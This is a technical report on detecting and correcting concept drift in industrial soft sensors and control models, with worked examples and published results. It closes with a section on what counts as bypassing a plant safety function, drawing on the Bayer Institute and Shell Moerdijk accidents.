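DDM records the error rate, p, and its standard deviation, s, from the point where p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s exceeds the recorded p by two recorded standard deviations, and declares drift at three. Suppose a classifier reaches its best point after 400 predictions, with 40 errors. Then p is 10%, s is 1.5%, and the drift level is 14.5%. If the classifier gets 25 of the next 100 predictions wrong, p rises to 13% and p + s just passes the drift level. The rate of new errors has more than doubled, from 10% to 25%, but DDM needs 100 more checked predictions to detect the change because p still includes the earlier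 400.

EDDM, a variant of DDM, measures the distance between successive errors. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, recommend it over DDM for gradual change, but note that its sensitivity to noise causes more false alarms. Neither method suits a soft sensor well. Wang et al. (2025), in *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression*, explain that engineers must first choose a cut-off that turns a continuous error into "right" or "wrong". With a cut-off of 0.5 percentage points of purity, neither method would register an error that grows from 0.1 to 0.4 points.

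### Waiting for the laboratory

The time from the start of drift to an alarm is roughly

samples needed × time between samples + time for the laboratory to report

The choice of formula affects only the number of samples needed to detect drift, and often not by much. The textbook chapter compares CUSUM with the exponentially weighted moving average, a chart that gives recent residuals more weight. At the same rate of false alarms, the moving average detects a shift of one standard deviation in 10.36 samples, compared with 10.38 for CUSUM. That is about half an hour sooner at one sample a day, whereas taking three samples a day instead of one would detect the shift almost a week sooner.

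Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) write in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining can take hours or days in process plants, and that biased estimates can meanwhile affect control, alarms and production scheduling. This delay matters most when a controller acts on the soft sensor's estimate, because an operator who only reads the estimate may notice that it disagrees with other instruments.

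An online analyser that reports every minute shortens the time needed to detect drift, but not in proportion to the number of extra samples. Residuals a minute apart share the same passing disturbances, so they aren't independent, and a CUSUM chart with the usual settings would give false alarms far more often than once in 465 samples. Engineers have to space out the samples or allow for the correlation.

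Drift in forecasts also takes time to notice, because nobody can check a prediction about the next hour until the hour is over. In predictive maintenance, the prediction is checked against a breakdown, which may be months away. The breakdown may also never happen, because a crew that replaces a part on the model's advice usually does not find out how long the old part would have lasted.

The textbook chapter describes a partial remedy called a "headstart", in which both sums begin at half the threshold instead of at zero. This cuts the average time to find a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 samples to 6.4, but false alarms come every 430 samples instead of every 465. The headstart helps only if the shift is present when the chart starts, so it suits the days after a shutdown or a change to the model.

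### Watching the inputs

Input monitors avoid the wait because they need no measured answer. CUSUM does not require prediction errors, so an engineer can apply it to an input such as feed temperature. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) used CUSUM and Page-Hinkley this way, along with ADWIN, which looks for a change in the average within a window of data. DDM cannot monitor inputs because it counts prediction errors.

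Checking inputs one at a time misses changes in how they move together. Process engineers have long used principal component analysis (PCA) for this. They put past readings on a common scale, by subtracting each input's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and find the few directions along which the readings vary most. These directions are the principal components. A new reading x has a position tᵢ along each component, and λᵢ is the normal variance of those positions. Two statistics then describe the reading:

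T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₐ²/λₐ

SPE = ‖x − x̂‖²

T² measures how far the reading lies from the average along the *a* components the engineers kept. The squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far the reading lies from x̂, its reconstruction from those components alone, so SPE is large when the inputs no longer move together as they used to.

For example, a pump's flow and power consumption might have a correlation of 0.9. The component along which both rise together then has a variance of 1.9, and the remaining direction has a variance of 0.1. If flow and power are both three standard deviations above average, T² is 9.5, against a normal average of 1, and SPE is zero. The pump is working unusually hard, but flow and power still have their usual relationship. If flow is 1.5 standard deviations above average and power is 1.5 below, T² is zero and SPE is 4.5, which is 45 times its normal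 average. Each of these readings is unremarkable alone, but together they suggest a bad meter or a change in the pump.

PCA describes relations between inputs as straight lines. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does not depend on that. It compares a window of old readings, a, with a window of recent ones, b:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

The function k scores how similar two readings are, commonly from 1 for identical readings towards 0 for distant ones. If both windows come from the same conditions, readings are as similar across the windows as within them, and the terms nearly cancel. If conditions have changed, the last average, which compares readings across the windows, shrinks and MMD² grows. To set a limit, engineers can shuffle the readings between the windows many times and see how large MMD² becomes by chance. MMD² responds to changes in the spread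 and shape of the distribution as well as its average, but it does not show which input changed. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* notes that such comparisons may need more data as the number of inputs grows, and can be poor at detecting gradual drift.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) states the assumption behind all input monitors, that a change in the inputs or in the model's predictions indicates a potential loss of performance. The heat exchanger from the previous section shows two ways this assumption can fail. A monitor of the heat load, the model's only input, would have missed the fouling because the load did not change. It would also have given an alarm at 1,500 kW, even for a model that had learned the right formula.

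*Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) warns that input monitors can trigger unnecessary retraining, and gives this as a reason error monitors are popular. SPE watches the correlations between inputs. According to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, methods that do this can give false alarms when a coincidental correlation shifts.

An input monitor works better with more measurements. If the engineers had included the exchanger's measured temperature difference alongside the load, fouling would have changed the usual relation between the two and raised the SPE. In a control loop, the monitor has to cover the variables that the controller adjusts as well as the one it holds steady.

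Limits are hard to set in a plant because normal behaviour fluctuates. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) calls fixed thresholds unviable for industrial data streams and uses limits that adjust as new data arrive. This reduces false alarms, but a limit that follows the data can also follow slow drift and so miss it, much as the running average can in the Page-Hinkley test. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), a paper on soft sensors, gives a simpler rule of thumb, which is to retrain when a metric has exceeded its threshold for several windows in a row. If the windows are daily and three in a row are required, a single odd day does not trigger retraining, but the response to real drift comes two days later.

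### Telling drift from a fault

Running both kinds of monitor narrows down the explanations for an alarm, but each combination can still have several causes.

| | Inputs look normal | Inputs look unusual |
|---|---|---|
| **Residuals look normal** | A healthy model, or drift that no measurement has yet revealed | New conditions that the model handles well, or a recent fault with laboratory results still to come |
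| **Residuals look large** | Fouling, a leaking tube, or a laboratory instrument out of calibration | A load outside the training range, a new feedstock, or a failed input sensor |

Each cell in the bottom row contains at least one cause that calls for a new model and one that calls for a repair. More sensitive statistics would not help tell these causes apart, because that requires knowing what happened in the plant.

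Much of that information is in the maintenance log. For example, a note that a crew replaced a thermometer can show what changed when a month of residuals cannot. Zong and colleagues built ROAM, a system in which a large language model reads shift logs, maintenance records and early process signals at the start of each new operating period. The model then rates the evidence for five kinds of mismatch: a constant offset in the measurements, a change in their scale, a hidden change of load, a change in how fast the process responds, and a change in the relation between the soft sensor's internal state and its output.

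Zong and colleagues tested ROAM on a mineral thickening process and a public penicillin fermentation dataset. Small corrections based on its output reduced the soft sensors' average error by more than 20% in the main types of shift. The method needs usable records and assumes that conditions stay broadly the same within each operating period. None of its five categories is specifically a plant fault. A leaking tube could look like a hidden load or a changed relation, and a correction would mask its effect, so an engineer still has to investigate why the mismatch arose.

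### Drift in a simulated 3D printer

The 2026 case study in 3D printing tested a drift monitor inside a working control loop, with a heat-transfer simulation in place of the printer. The simulated process was directed energy deposition, in which a laser melts metal as a nozzle lays it down, and the simulated part was a ten-layer square. A neural network predicted the temperature and depth of the pool of molten metal over the next 50 time steps, and a model predictive controller used those predictions to set the laser's power.

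Between steps 2,000 and 2,200, the researchers gradually changed the metal's properties from those of pure stainless steel to those of a blend with 7.3% of a different steel. To make the test severe, they applied the change to the whole simulated part and made it larger than anything seen in experiments.

Their detector is a monitor of error that uses more than the size of the error. After each new measurement, it calculates the gradient, which is the direction and amount by which each parameter in the network's last layer would have to change to alter the error. While the model fits the process, these gradients scatter around a stable average. When the process changes, they begin to lean consistently to one side. The detector smooths them,

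z(t) = λ × g(t) + (1 − λ) × z(t−1)

where g(t) is the latest gradient and λ = 0.02 gives a memory of about 50 steps. It then measures the distance of z from the normal average, ḡ, with a T² statistic like the one above:

T² = (z − ḡ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − ḡ)

where Σ describes the gradients' normal spread. The researchers used 3,000 steps of undisturbed printing to find ḡ and Σ, and another 3,000 to set the alarm limit, aiming for one false alarm in 10,000 steps. T² had regular peaks whenever the printer began a new layer, so the reference data had to include those.

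The alarm came 239 steps after the change began, or about eight and a half seconds at a control interval of 35.5 milliseconds. The melt pool's temperature did not clearly depart from its target until around step 2,250, so the alarm came just before the visible effect. The network was then updated, and control improved.

At step 4,871 the detector gave another alarm, although the researchers had changed nothing. They attribute it to the height of the nozzle, which rises with every layer. The updated model had learned from a short stretch of printing at one height and was now working at another. This is input shift rather than concept drift, and the researchers acknowledge that their detector does not distinguish the two. In a second experiment, which limited the depth of the melt pool, the detector gave three alarms. The researchers attribute these partly to the controller, which kept the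 process in conditions the training data had not covered.

The alarm limit depends on stationarity, the assumption that the gradients' statistics stay constant while the process is normal. This does not hold for a part that grows taller. The researchers also assume that drift is infrequent and does not recur, which excludes the seasonal changes common in outdoor plants. They describe the limit as a reference rather than a guarantee of the intended false-alarm rate, and suggest that repeated detection and updating can partly compensate for this.

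Repeated detection has gaps because, after each accepted update, the detector needs 700 steps of new data to calculate its new average and limit. In a simpler test on a small linear system, a new model took over at step 356 and the detector was not ready again until step 1,056. Any drift in between would become part of the baseline that the detector treats as normal.

The reset detector's reliability also depended on how the network had been updated. Over 30 runs of the linear test, the detector missed the next drift in nine runs when the researchers had retrained the whole network and checked the result before use. When they had retrained only the last layer, it gave false alarms in 23 runs. When they had trained a small set of added parameters, it missed no drifts and gave false alarms in three runs.

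Drift is unlikely to be detected this quickly in soft sensors that are checked against laboratory results, because at one result a day, 239 measurements would take eight months. The study assumes that instruments measure the melt pool at every step, so the measured value for each prediction arrives 35.5 milliseconds later. Even so, the researchers monitored only the next-step forecast, because waiting for all 50 would have delayed the alarm. They acknowledge that changes mainly affecting the longer forecasts may be harder to detect.

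### Uncertainty estimates and range checks

Some models estimate their own uncertainty, for example by giving an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. A plant could ignore predictions with wide intervals, or a controller could stay further from its limits when the interval widens. The 3D-printing controller stayed further from its limits on melt-pool depth by applying them to the edges of the interval rather than to the middle.

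In their review of digital twins, Chen and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that more data would not remove, such as measurement noise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge, and may appear as disagreement among plausible models in conditions in which the plant has rarely operated. Operators could therefore test for unfamiliar conditions by training several models and checking whether their predictions diverge.

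Models can also agree on a wrong answer. A hundred decision trees trained on the clean exchanger's records would all make about the same 10 K error at 1,500 kW because they share the same limitation, and their close agreement would look like certainty. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* says more generally that uncertainty-based detectors rely on signals from the model, and that these signals may not fully capture changes in the process that generates the data.

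Conformal prediction offers a firmer guarantee and works with any model. Engineers keep some records out of training, calculate the model's error on each, and use those errors to set the width of the interval. With 99 such records and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1 K, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 1 K, and it will contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average.

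The guarantee requires the new reading to be exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. Drift breaks this condition. For the fouled exchanger at 1,000 kW, the interval would still run from 19 to 21 K while the true value was 25 K, so it would miss every time. The interval also wouldn't widen as a warning, because its width is calculated from the old errors. Even without drift, the 90% coverage is an average over all conditions, so the interval can be too narrow at high loads and too wide at low ones. Some versions widen the interval after each miss, but a miss can't be detected until the laboratory has reported.

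The 3D-printing study measured such a failure in its linear test system. After the system changed and before the model was updated, the model's 90% intervals contained almost none of the true values. The study compared the intervals with noise-free values, which is not a strict test of a 90% interval, but a fall to nearly zero leaves little doubt that the intervals failed. A controller that uses such intervals as safety margins loses that protection when the model's errors make it most necessary.

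Classifiers have the same problem with their confidence scores. Franck and colleagues found that the scores of a neural network trained to tell vehicles from animals in photographs were far too close to 0 and 1. A correction based on 10,000 test images fixed this, but they warn that corrected scores are not generally guaranteed to stay accurate once conditions change. They propose a CUSUM chart that compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. The chart works without access to the model's internals, which would suit a plant that buys its models from a supplier. Because it relies on outcomes, it is subject to the same delay as any monitor of error.

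Range checks are cruder but easier to trust, because an engineer can read the rule and test it in minutes. The plant records the highest and lowest value of each input in the training data and flags any reading outside them. This would catch the 1,500 kW load at once but miss the pump with high flow and low power, because each reading is within its own range. Engineers therefore often add SPE or a measure of distance to the nearest training record. ROAM uses a distance of this kind to shrink its corrections as the plant moves away from known operation, and far enough away it returns to the original soft sensor. That soft sensor has no data from those conditions either, so the plant also needs a fallback that does not use the model.

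## Can a drifting model be corrected safely while the plant runs?

Once a monitor shows that a model no longer fits, engineers can switch to a fallback, keep using the model but trust it less, or change the model. Changes range from adding a constant to the output to retraining a whole neural network. Experiments on recorded and simulated data show that updates often reduce the error substantially. Some updates made a model worse, so the safety of a correction depends on how engineers limit it and how they test it before the plant relies on it.

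### Correcting the output

Bias correction leaves the model alone and adds a constant, b, to its predictions. When a laboratory result arrives, engineers compare it with the corrected prediction for the moment when the sample left the pipe, and then adjust the constant:

b(new) = b(old) + w × (laboratory value − corrected prediction)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how far one sample can move the estimate. With w = 1, a sample wrong by 5 units shifts the next predictions by 5 units. With w = 0.2, it shifts them by only 1 unit, but a real offset of 5 units then takes ten samples to shrink to about half a unit.

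A simple bias update can be enough to correct a drifting model. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) compared soft sensors on records from a refinery's fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Near the end of the records, operating conditions seemed to change considerably, and the predictions of all the advanced sensors drifted away from the measurements. The researchers judged that a bias update would probably fix them. A simpler reference sensor with three inputs performed well through the change, although it had the largest average error when the researchers split the records at random. In this case, accuracy on randomly split records was a poor guide to which sensor would cope with new conditions.

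Adding a constant to a model's predictions fully corrects them only if the error is the same at every load. For the fouled heat exchanger at 1,000 kW, the model predicts a temperature difference of 20 K when the exchanger needs 25 K, so engineers add 5 K. At 400 kW, the exchanger needs 10 K. The original model predicts 8 K and the corrected one predicts 13 K, so the correction increases the error from 2 K to 3 K. Multiplying every prediction by 1.25 would be right at both loads, but engineers cannot tell which correction to use from records at 1,000 kW alone.

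### Refitting the model

Moving-window retraining refits the model to the most recent records and drops the oldest. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (Peng, Khuat and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most common ways to keep a model current when measurements are scarce. A longer window reduces the error from noise but makes the model slower to follow drift. Suppose the model's offset grows by 0.05 K a day, daily laboratory results scatter by 1 K, and engineers estimate the offset by averaging the results in the window. With a 10-day window, noise contributes an error of about 0.3 K and the average lags the drift by 0.2 K. With a 90-day window, the error from noise falls to 0.1 K but the lag grows to 2.2 K.

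Sudden changes are harder to correct for. If a crew cleans the exchanger halfway through the window, a model refitted to all the records predicts about 22.5 K at 1,000 kW, which is wrong for both the fouled exchanger and the clean one.

Recursive methods adjust the parameters after each measurement instead of refitting from scratch. A common version, recursive least squares with forgetting, multiplies each record's weight by a factor λ at every step, so λ = 0.98 gives a memory of about 50 samples. During long periods of steady operation, records from other loads lose their weight. Noise can then push the parameters a long way while the error at the current load stays small, so nobody notices until the load changes.

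Just-in-time learning builds a small local model for each prediction, using the past records most similar to the current inputs. *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model* (Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method can be very accurate but needs more computing and memory, and may fail in operating conditions missing from the plant's records. Fouling adds another difficulty because the records with the most similar loads may predate the buildup of deposits.

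An ensemble keeps several models and gives more weight to those with the smallest recent errors. This suits drift that recurs. A plant could keep one model of the clean exchanger and one of the fouled exchanger, and the weight would move back to the clean model after each cleaning. But if the weights are positive and add up to one, the combined prediction always lies between the members' predictions. If UA fell to 35 kW/K, the exchanger would need a temperature difference of 28.6 K at 1,000 kW, which no mixture of the two models' predictions of 20 K and 25 K can reach. *Data-Based Design of Multi-Model Inferential Sensors* (2023) warns that abrupt switches between models can destabilize a controller that uses the estimate.

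Transfer learning starts from the old parameters and trains them a little further on new data. Engineers may retrain the whole network or only its last layer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method widely used for large language models, freezes each table of weights, W, and adds a small trainable correction:

W′ = W + B × A

B and A are narrow tables with far fewer entries than W. In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, the 3D-printing study, the network had 796,594 parameters and the correction had only 7,476. Deleting the correction restores the original network exactly.

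Plants can make these updates on a schedule or in response to an alarm. A monthly schedule would leave a sudden change uncorrected for 15 days on average. A very frequent schedule replaces models that still work, and each replacement could introduce an error. Updating only after an alarm avoids needless updates, but it doesn't correct drift that the detector misses.

### Results from a steelworks, a power station and a mineral thickener

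Zhao, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series*, used about seven months of records from a Chinese steelworks that sinters iron ore, heating fine ore until it fuses into lumps. Each of the 2,283 records covers a two-hour cycle, and laboratory results for the product arrive late. The researchers trained a neural network on the first 1,500 cycles and then went through the rest in order.

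Before making predictions, their system used maximum mean discrepancy to compare recent inputs with those from its last update. It retrained only the output layer after a mild shift, the upper layers as well after a moderate shift, and the whole network after a severe one. Few of the newest cycles had laboratory results, so the system added similar older cycles and slightly altered copies to its training set.

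The system's average error across five quality measures was 1.18%, compared with 2.25% for the next best of five other methods. When the researchers shuffled the records, which largely removes drift, the system's error was 1.09%, so it lost little accuracy when it had to work in time order. The fairest baseline is the same network without updates, but the researchers compare the two only in charts and don't report the baseline's average error. Both start with similar errors, and then the baseline's error rises, with spikes near several of the detected shifts.

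Percentage errors make these results look better than they are because the ore's composition varies so little. On average, the system explained only 23% of the variation in the quality measures. For iron content, it did worse than always predicting the average of the test data.

Ashraf and colleagues examined how much of a network to retrain. Their network estimated the pressure drop of exhaust gas across an air preheater, which warms incoming air, in a 660 MW power station. They trained it on January data in batches of five or eight days. In April, its daily error exceeded twice the original test error three times in a row. They then retrained it on the batch in which it had failed and the one before it, and measured its error over the rest of the month.

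| Method of retraining | Error with 5-day batches | Error with 8-day batches |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| All layers | 0.067 | 0.038 |
| Ensemble | 0.056 | 0.065 |

The original test errors were 0.038 and 0.039, so the best updates restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The trigger rule implies that the frozen model's daily error had passed about 0.076, but the researchers don't report what its error would have been over the rest of April. They recommend the ensemble for five-day batches, although retraining the last layer gave a lower error.

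More data can support changes to more parameters, which may explain why retraining all layers did best with eight days of data and worst with five. One failure at one plant is too little evidence to establish that rule. The researchers also averaged the readings over ten minutes in January and eight in April, so some of the apparent drift may have come from this difference in averaging.

Zong and colleagues avoided retraining altogether. In ROAM, their system for correcting soft sensors with the help of plant logs, the soft sensor itself stays frozen. For each of the five kinds of mismatch, the language model gives a direction, a strength and a confidence. These form a starting estimate, which ROAM revises as delayed measurements and process signals arrive. In simplified form, the result is

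output = original prediction + γ × α × c

where c is the estimated correction. The factor α approaches zero when the correction is small compared with its uncertainty, and γ shrinks when uncertainty is high or the mismatch is unlike any in the training data.

The table gives average errors from the test on a mineral thickener, a tank in which solids settle out of slurry. Visible shifts, such as a sustained high load, show up in the soft sensor's inputs, while hidden shifts, such as a failure in dosing the chemical that helps solids settle, barely show up there.

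| Version | Error, hidden shifts | Error, visible shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen soft sensor | 22.96 | 0.67 |
| Last layer retrained | 22.57 | 0.55 |
| Whole network retrained | 22.90 | 0.48 |
| ROAM with delayed measurements only | 20.46 | 0.66 |
| ROAM with all evidence except the language model | 18.47 | 0.56 |
| Full ROAM | 18.33 | 0.55 |
| ROAM without the limits on its corrections | 5.31 | 0.73 |

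Retraining hardly helped with hidden shifts, while ROAM reduced the error by a fifth. About 97% of that reduction came without the language model, and replacing it with any of three others changed the errors by no more than 5%. The delayed measurements helped much more than the language model did, but the thickener test had a target value for every minute. A plant that takes one laboratory sample per eight-hour shift might have no new measurement to learn from during an operating period of five hours, the length used in the test.

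The last row shows that removing the limits cut the error on hidden shifts by more than two thirds, but made the error on visible shifts larger than the frozen sensor's. Even with the limits, ROAM sometimes made errors worse. For one of the seven types of soft sensor tested, its corrections increased the average error under instrument faults from 2.50 to 2.67. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee an improvement in every case.

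### How an update can make a model worse

Training on recent data can erase what a network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ashraf and colleagues trace the finding to experiments published in 1989 and 1990, in which simple networks forgot a great deal after training on even small amounts of new data. In a plant, a network is most likely to lose what it learned about rare conditions such as start-ups and emergency load reductions, because a month of recent records may contain none. Zhao and colleagues removed start-up and shutdown periods from the sintering data because they did not represent stable production, so their results do not show how their system would handle those periods.

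In the 3D-printing study, one version of the network retrained after every measurement and showed what may have been forgetting. It worked normally within a layer but repeatedly overshot the target temperature at the start of a new one, a brief phase that differs from the rest of the print. It was unstable even before the researchers changed the metal. The researchers suggest that the network was fitted too closely to recent conditions, and that constant changes to the model also disturbed the controller's decisions.

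An update can also make the model treat a developing fault as normal. Suppose a leak makes the exchanger model's error grow by 0.05 K a day, and a daily bias correction uses w = 0.2. The correction lags slightly behind the error, so the residual settles at 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 K. After 100 days, the leak accounts for 5 K of error, but the residual is still 0.25 K and may never set off an alarm. The leak shows up instead in the accumulated correction, b, which has reached 4.75 K. Engineers should chart b as well, and investigate when it passes a set limit.

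A model retrained on a small batch of data can easily fit noise. A network with thousands of adjustable parameters can match 30 laboratory results almost perfectly, including their errors, and then predict the next result badly. Retraining fewer parameters reduces this risk, and so does checking the network on samples left out of training.

Corrupted data can do more lasting damage because the errors may all be in the same direction. If a thermometer starts to read 5 K high and the model learns from its readings, the model's predictions will include the same error, and comparing them with the thermometer will no longer reveal it. Anyone who can alter the training data can also corrupt the model deliberately, so plants need to control and record changes to those data.

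### Does a self-updating model keep its validation?

Supporters of continuous learning can point out that a plant keeps changing even if its model is frozen, so a validation test shows only that the two matched at the time of the test. The 3D-printing controller was supposed to keep the pool of molten metal below a maximum depth. With a frozen network, the pool exceeded that depth in 46% of the steps in which the limit applied, compared with 18% for a network that retrained after every measurement. The retraining was unstable, but by this measure it was much better than no retraining.

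By contrast, Zong and colleagues argue that changing the parameters of a validated model invalidates its certification and may break behaviour that used to be correct. Engineers who tested the original model know how it responds to a start-up or a failed sensor. An updated model may respond differently in conditions that the new data did not include, and nobody can repeat a full set of tests after every measurement.

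The two arguments concern different benefits of validation. Validation showed that the model was accurate and how it behaved across the tested conditions. Drift reduces that accuracy, and retraining changes the model, so the earlier tests no longer show how it behaves. Continuous learning can restore accuracy in the conditions where the plant has recently been running. It cannot show that the new model is safe in other conditions, and a controller may need its model most in conditions it has not met for months. That is a strong reason not to let a model with authority over the plant change without further checks, whether or not the rules also require formal approval.

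Freezing the model and correcting its output only partly solves the problem, because the plant acts on the sum of the original prediction and the correction, and the earlier validation covers only the prediction. A fixed limit on the correction would help. If the correction can never exceed 2 K, engineers can test in advance whether the plant stays safe when the estimate is wrong by an extra 2 K in either direction. Zong and colleagues describe ROAM's correction as bounded, but their published formula only scales it down and sets no fixed maximum, so engineers who wanted this assurance would have to add one.

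*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin, 2025) proposes computing a region of parameter values in which every possible model provably meets a written specification. If an update puts the parameters outside that region, the method moves them back in, whatever data or training algorithm produced the update. The proof is only as useful as the specification, and it does not show that the model matches the plant. For example, a specification written for a clean heat exchanger could exclude a model that correctly describes a fouled one.

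### Testing the new model beside the old one

A side-by-side trial lets engineers test an update before it can affect the process. In the 3D-printing study, the best-performing version of the controller worked this way. After a drift alarm, the live model kept control for 50 steps and then for another 300 while the system collected data. The system retrained a copy of the model on those data, and for a further 50 steps both models made predictions from the same inputs. At each step it calculated

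d = error of the copy − error of the live model

and then resampled these differences 10,000 times, in blocks of three consecutive steps, to judge whether the copy was better by more than chance would explain. The copy took over only if it passed at the 5% significance level. After three failures in a row, the system could stop and call for a person.

This version missed its target temperature by 34.7 K on average, compared with 43.3 K for the network that retrained at every step and 56.5 K for the frozen one. The melt pool was too deep in 15.5% of steps, the lowest figure of the three, but the controller was designed to keep this to 5% or less. Part of the excess came during the 400 steps when the outdated model was still in control and the system was gathering data. Those steps took less than 20 seconds in the simulated printer. A soft sensor with one laboratory result a day would need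 almost a year to collect the 350 measurements used for training and testing.

A copy that is no better than the live model has about a 5% chance of passing the statistical test on each attempt, and about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. The test also covers only recent conditions. The first update passed but did not prevent the later alarm that the researchers attribute to the rising nozzle.

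A side-by-side trial tests a soft sensor more thoroughly than it tests a controller. During the trial, the new model only predicts the results of moves that the live controller has chosen, so the trial does not show what would happen if the new model chose the moves. An optimiser tends to pick options that its model overrates, and some of those may never have come up during the trial. A new control model therefore needs a further period of advising operators or working within narrow limits before it is given the old model's full authority.

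Engineers can fill some of the gaps by keeping records of rare events, such as start-ups, load reductions and past faults, out of the training data and testing every candidate model on them. These records can be misleading after concept drift, because temperatures recorded during a start-up with a clean heat exchanger are no longer correct for a fouled one. A candidate whose predictions differ from the old records by a few kelvin may therefore be right, but one that predicts an impossible temperature has failed.

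Plants should also keep the previous version of the model, along with its bias correction and alarm limits, so that operators can undo a bad update quickly. With LoRA, this means storing only the small correction. The 3D-printing researchers suggest keeping a library of tested corrections for conditions that return, but they have not tried it. Restoring an earlier version also brings back the mismatch that prompted the update, so operators will have to widen the controller's safety margins or switch to the fallback.

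## What counts as bypassing a safety function, and how could an AI component cause it?

Plants sometimes have to switch off a safety function on purpose, for example to test it. A trip may go years without being needed, and a part can fail without anyone noticing. According to HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, the chance of a hidden failure grows with time, so technicians test the equipment at intervals. To test a high-pressure trip, they make its sensor report a high pressure, which shuts down the plant unless they bypass the sensor first. Start-up can also require a bypass. A trip that stops a pump whenever the flow is low would keep the pump from ever starting, because nothing flows until it runs.

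### How plants control authorised bypasses

Engineers also call a bypass an override or an inhibit. HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for inspectors of offshore oil and gas installations, sorts overrides by where they act. An input override disables one sensor. An output override acts in the shutdown logic or at the final valve, and an inter-trip override disables the shutdown function itself. HSE asks for special care with output and inter-trip overrides, because one valve may protect against several hazards. On the distillation column with three pressure transmitters, an input override on one transmitter leaves two that can still trip the heater, but an output override leaves the fuel gas on regardless of their readings.

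Companies control bypasses mainly with approvals, time limits and records. IEC 61511, as quoted by Instrumentation Tools, requires a log of every bypass. Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes a further requirement for compensating measures, which provide other protection while the function is off. For example, an operator might watch a local gauge, with orders to shut the heater down by hand. HSE expects more senior approval for safety-critical instruments, an assessment of the combined risk when several overrides are active, a briefing for the incoming shift, and regular audits. It lists an emergency-shutdown override that has lasted more than one shift among the matters that should concern an inspector.

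Some bypasses end automatically when a timer runs out. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2025), a bulletin for plant staff from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, advises a time limit long enough to get the process started but too short for an incident to develop. People can bypass timers too, and AIChE reports that bypassing one kind of furnace timer has caused many explosions and deaths. Deshpande, a process safety engineer at Total's US refining and petrochemicals company, writes that sites find bypasses hard to manage because operators often cannot easily look up what a function protects against, they may not be aware of the risk, and the site may put production first.

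### What the definition covers

Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary*, which follows IEC 61511, defines a bypass as an action or facility that prevents all or part of a safety instrumented system from working. Systems that use AI need a wider definition that covers actions and arrangements, authorised or not, that disable any safety function.

The wider definition includes protection outside the safety instrumented system. An alarm and the operator's response to it can together be a safety function, according to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, and a company may count on them to reduce a risk by a factor of up to ten. Hiding the alarm disables that function. The wider definition also includes unintentional bypasses. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018) lists an accident in which an interlock was bypassed by mistake after a site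 changed a safety device without updating its procedures or properly training its maintenance staff.

A valve that sticks because of corrosion has failed, but it hasn't been bypassed, because no action or arrangement stopped it from working. A safeguard that nobody planned cannot be bypassed either, so the test is whether the plant's risk assessment relies on the function. Rob Demain, who runs the security company e2e-assure, gave the most common informal reading of the agencies' phrase when he told Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* that safety-process bypasses happen "when AI recommendations override manual checks". Such an override is a bypass only if the risk assessment relies on the manual check. Otherwise, the plant has lost a useful practice but not a safety function.

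### Safeguards disabled, neglected and badly designed

On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers and injuring eight people. The vessel treated residue containing the pesticide methomyl. An interlock was meant to keep the residue out until the vessel held clean solvent at a minimum safe temperature. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2011) found that staff had intentionally overridden the interlock during start-up, as they had done before with managers' knowledge. This time the operators were busy with several equipment faults and did not fill the vessel with solvent. The concentrated methomyl then reacted uncontrollably.

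The interlock mattered only if the operators forgot the solvent. Earlier bypasses would have looked harmless whenever they remembered it, so a good record with the interlock off was no evidence that the plant did not need it. Bayer had also just upgraded its control system, and the CSB found that the plant had not properly configured the control board for the upgrade. The CSB later asked the company to examine the risk of someone deliberately bypassing a safeguard in every hazard analysis (reproduced in CSB, 2017).

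At Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, a reactor exploded in 2014 although the protective devices were working. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reconstructs the accident from the Dutch Safety Board's investigation. The plant was restarting after shutting down to replace its catalyst. Operators warmed the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. Liquid in a separation vessel then rose above its maximum level, and an automatic system closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it.

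Under the wider definition this was a bypass, because one safety function blocked another when the plant needed both. *Effects that Defeat Risk Reducing Measures* (Busby and Hughes, 2003) analyses fifty oil-drilling accidents, partly to show designers how one design can interfere with other safeguards. Moerdijk also lacked a safeguard, which is a different problem. Engineers had set up the control system for normal running, so it did not stop the process when temperature and pressure became unsafe during start-up.

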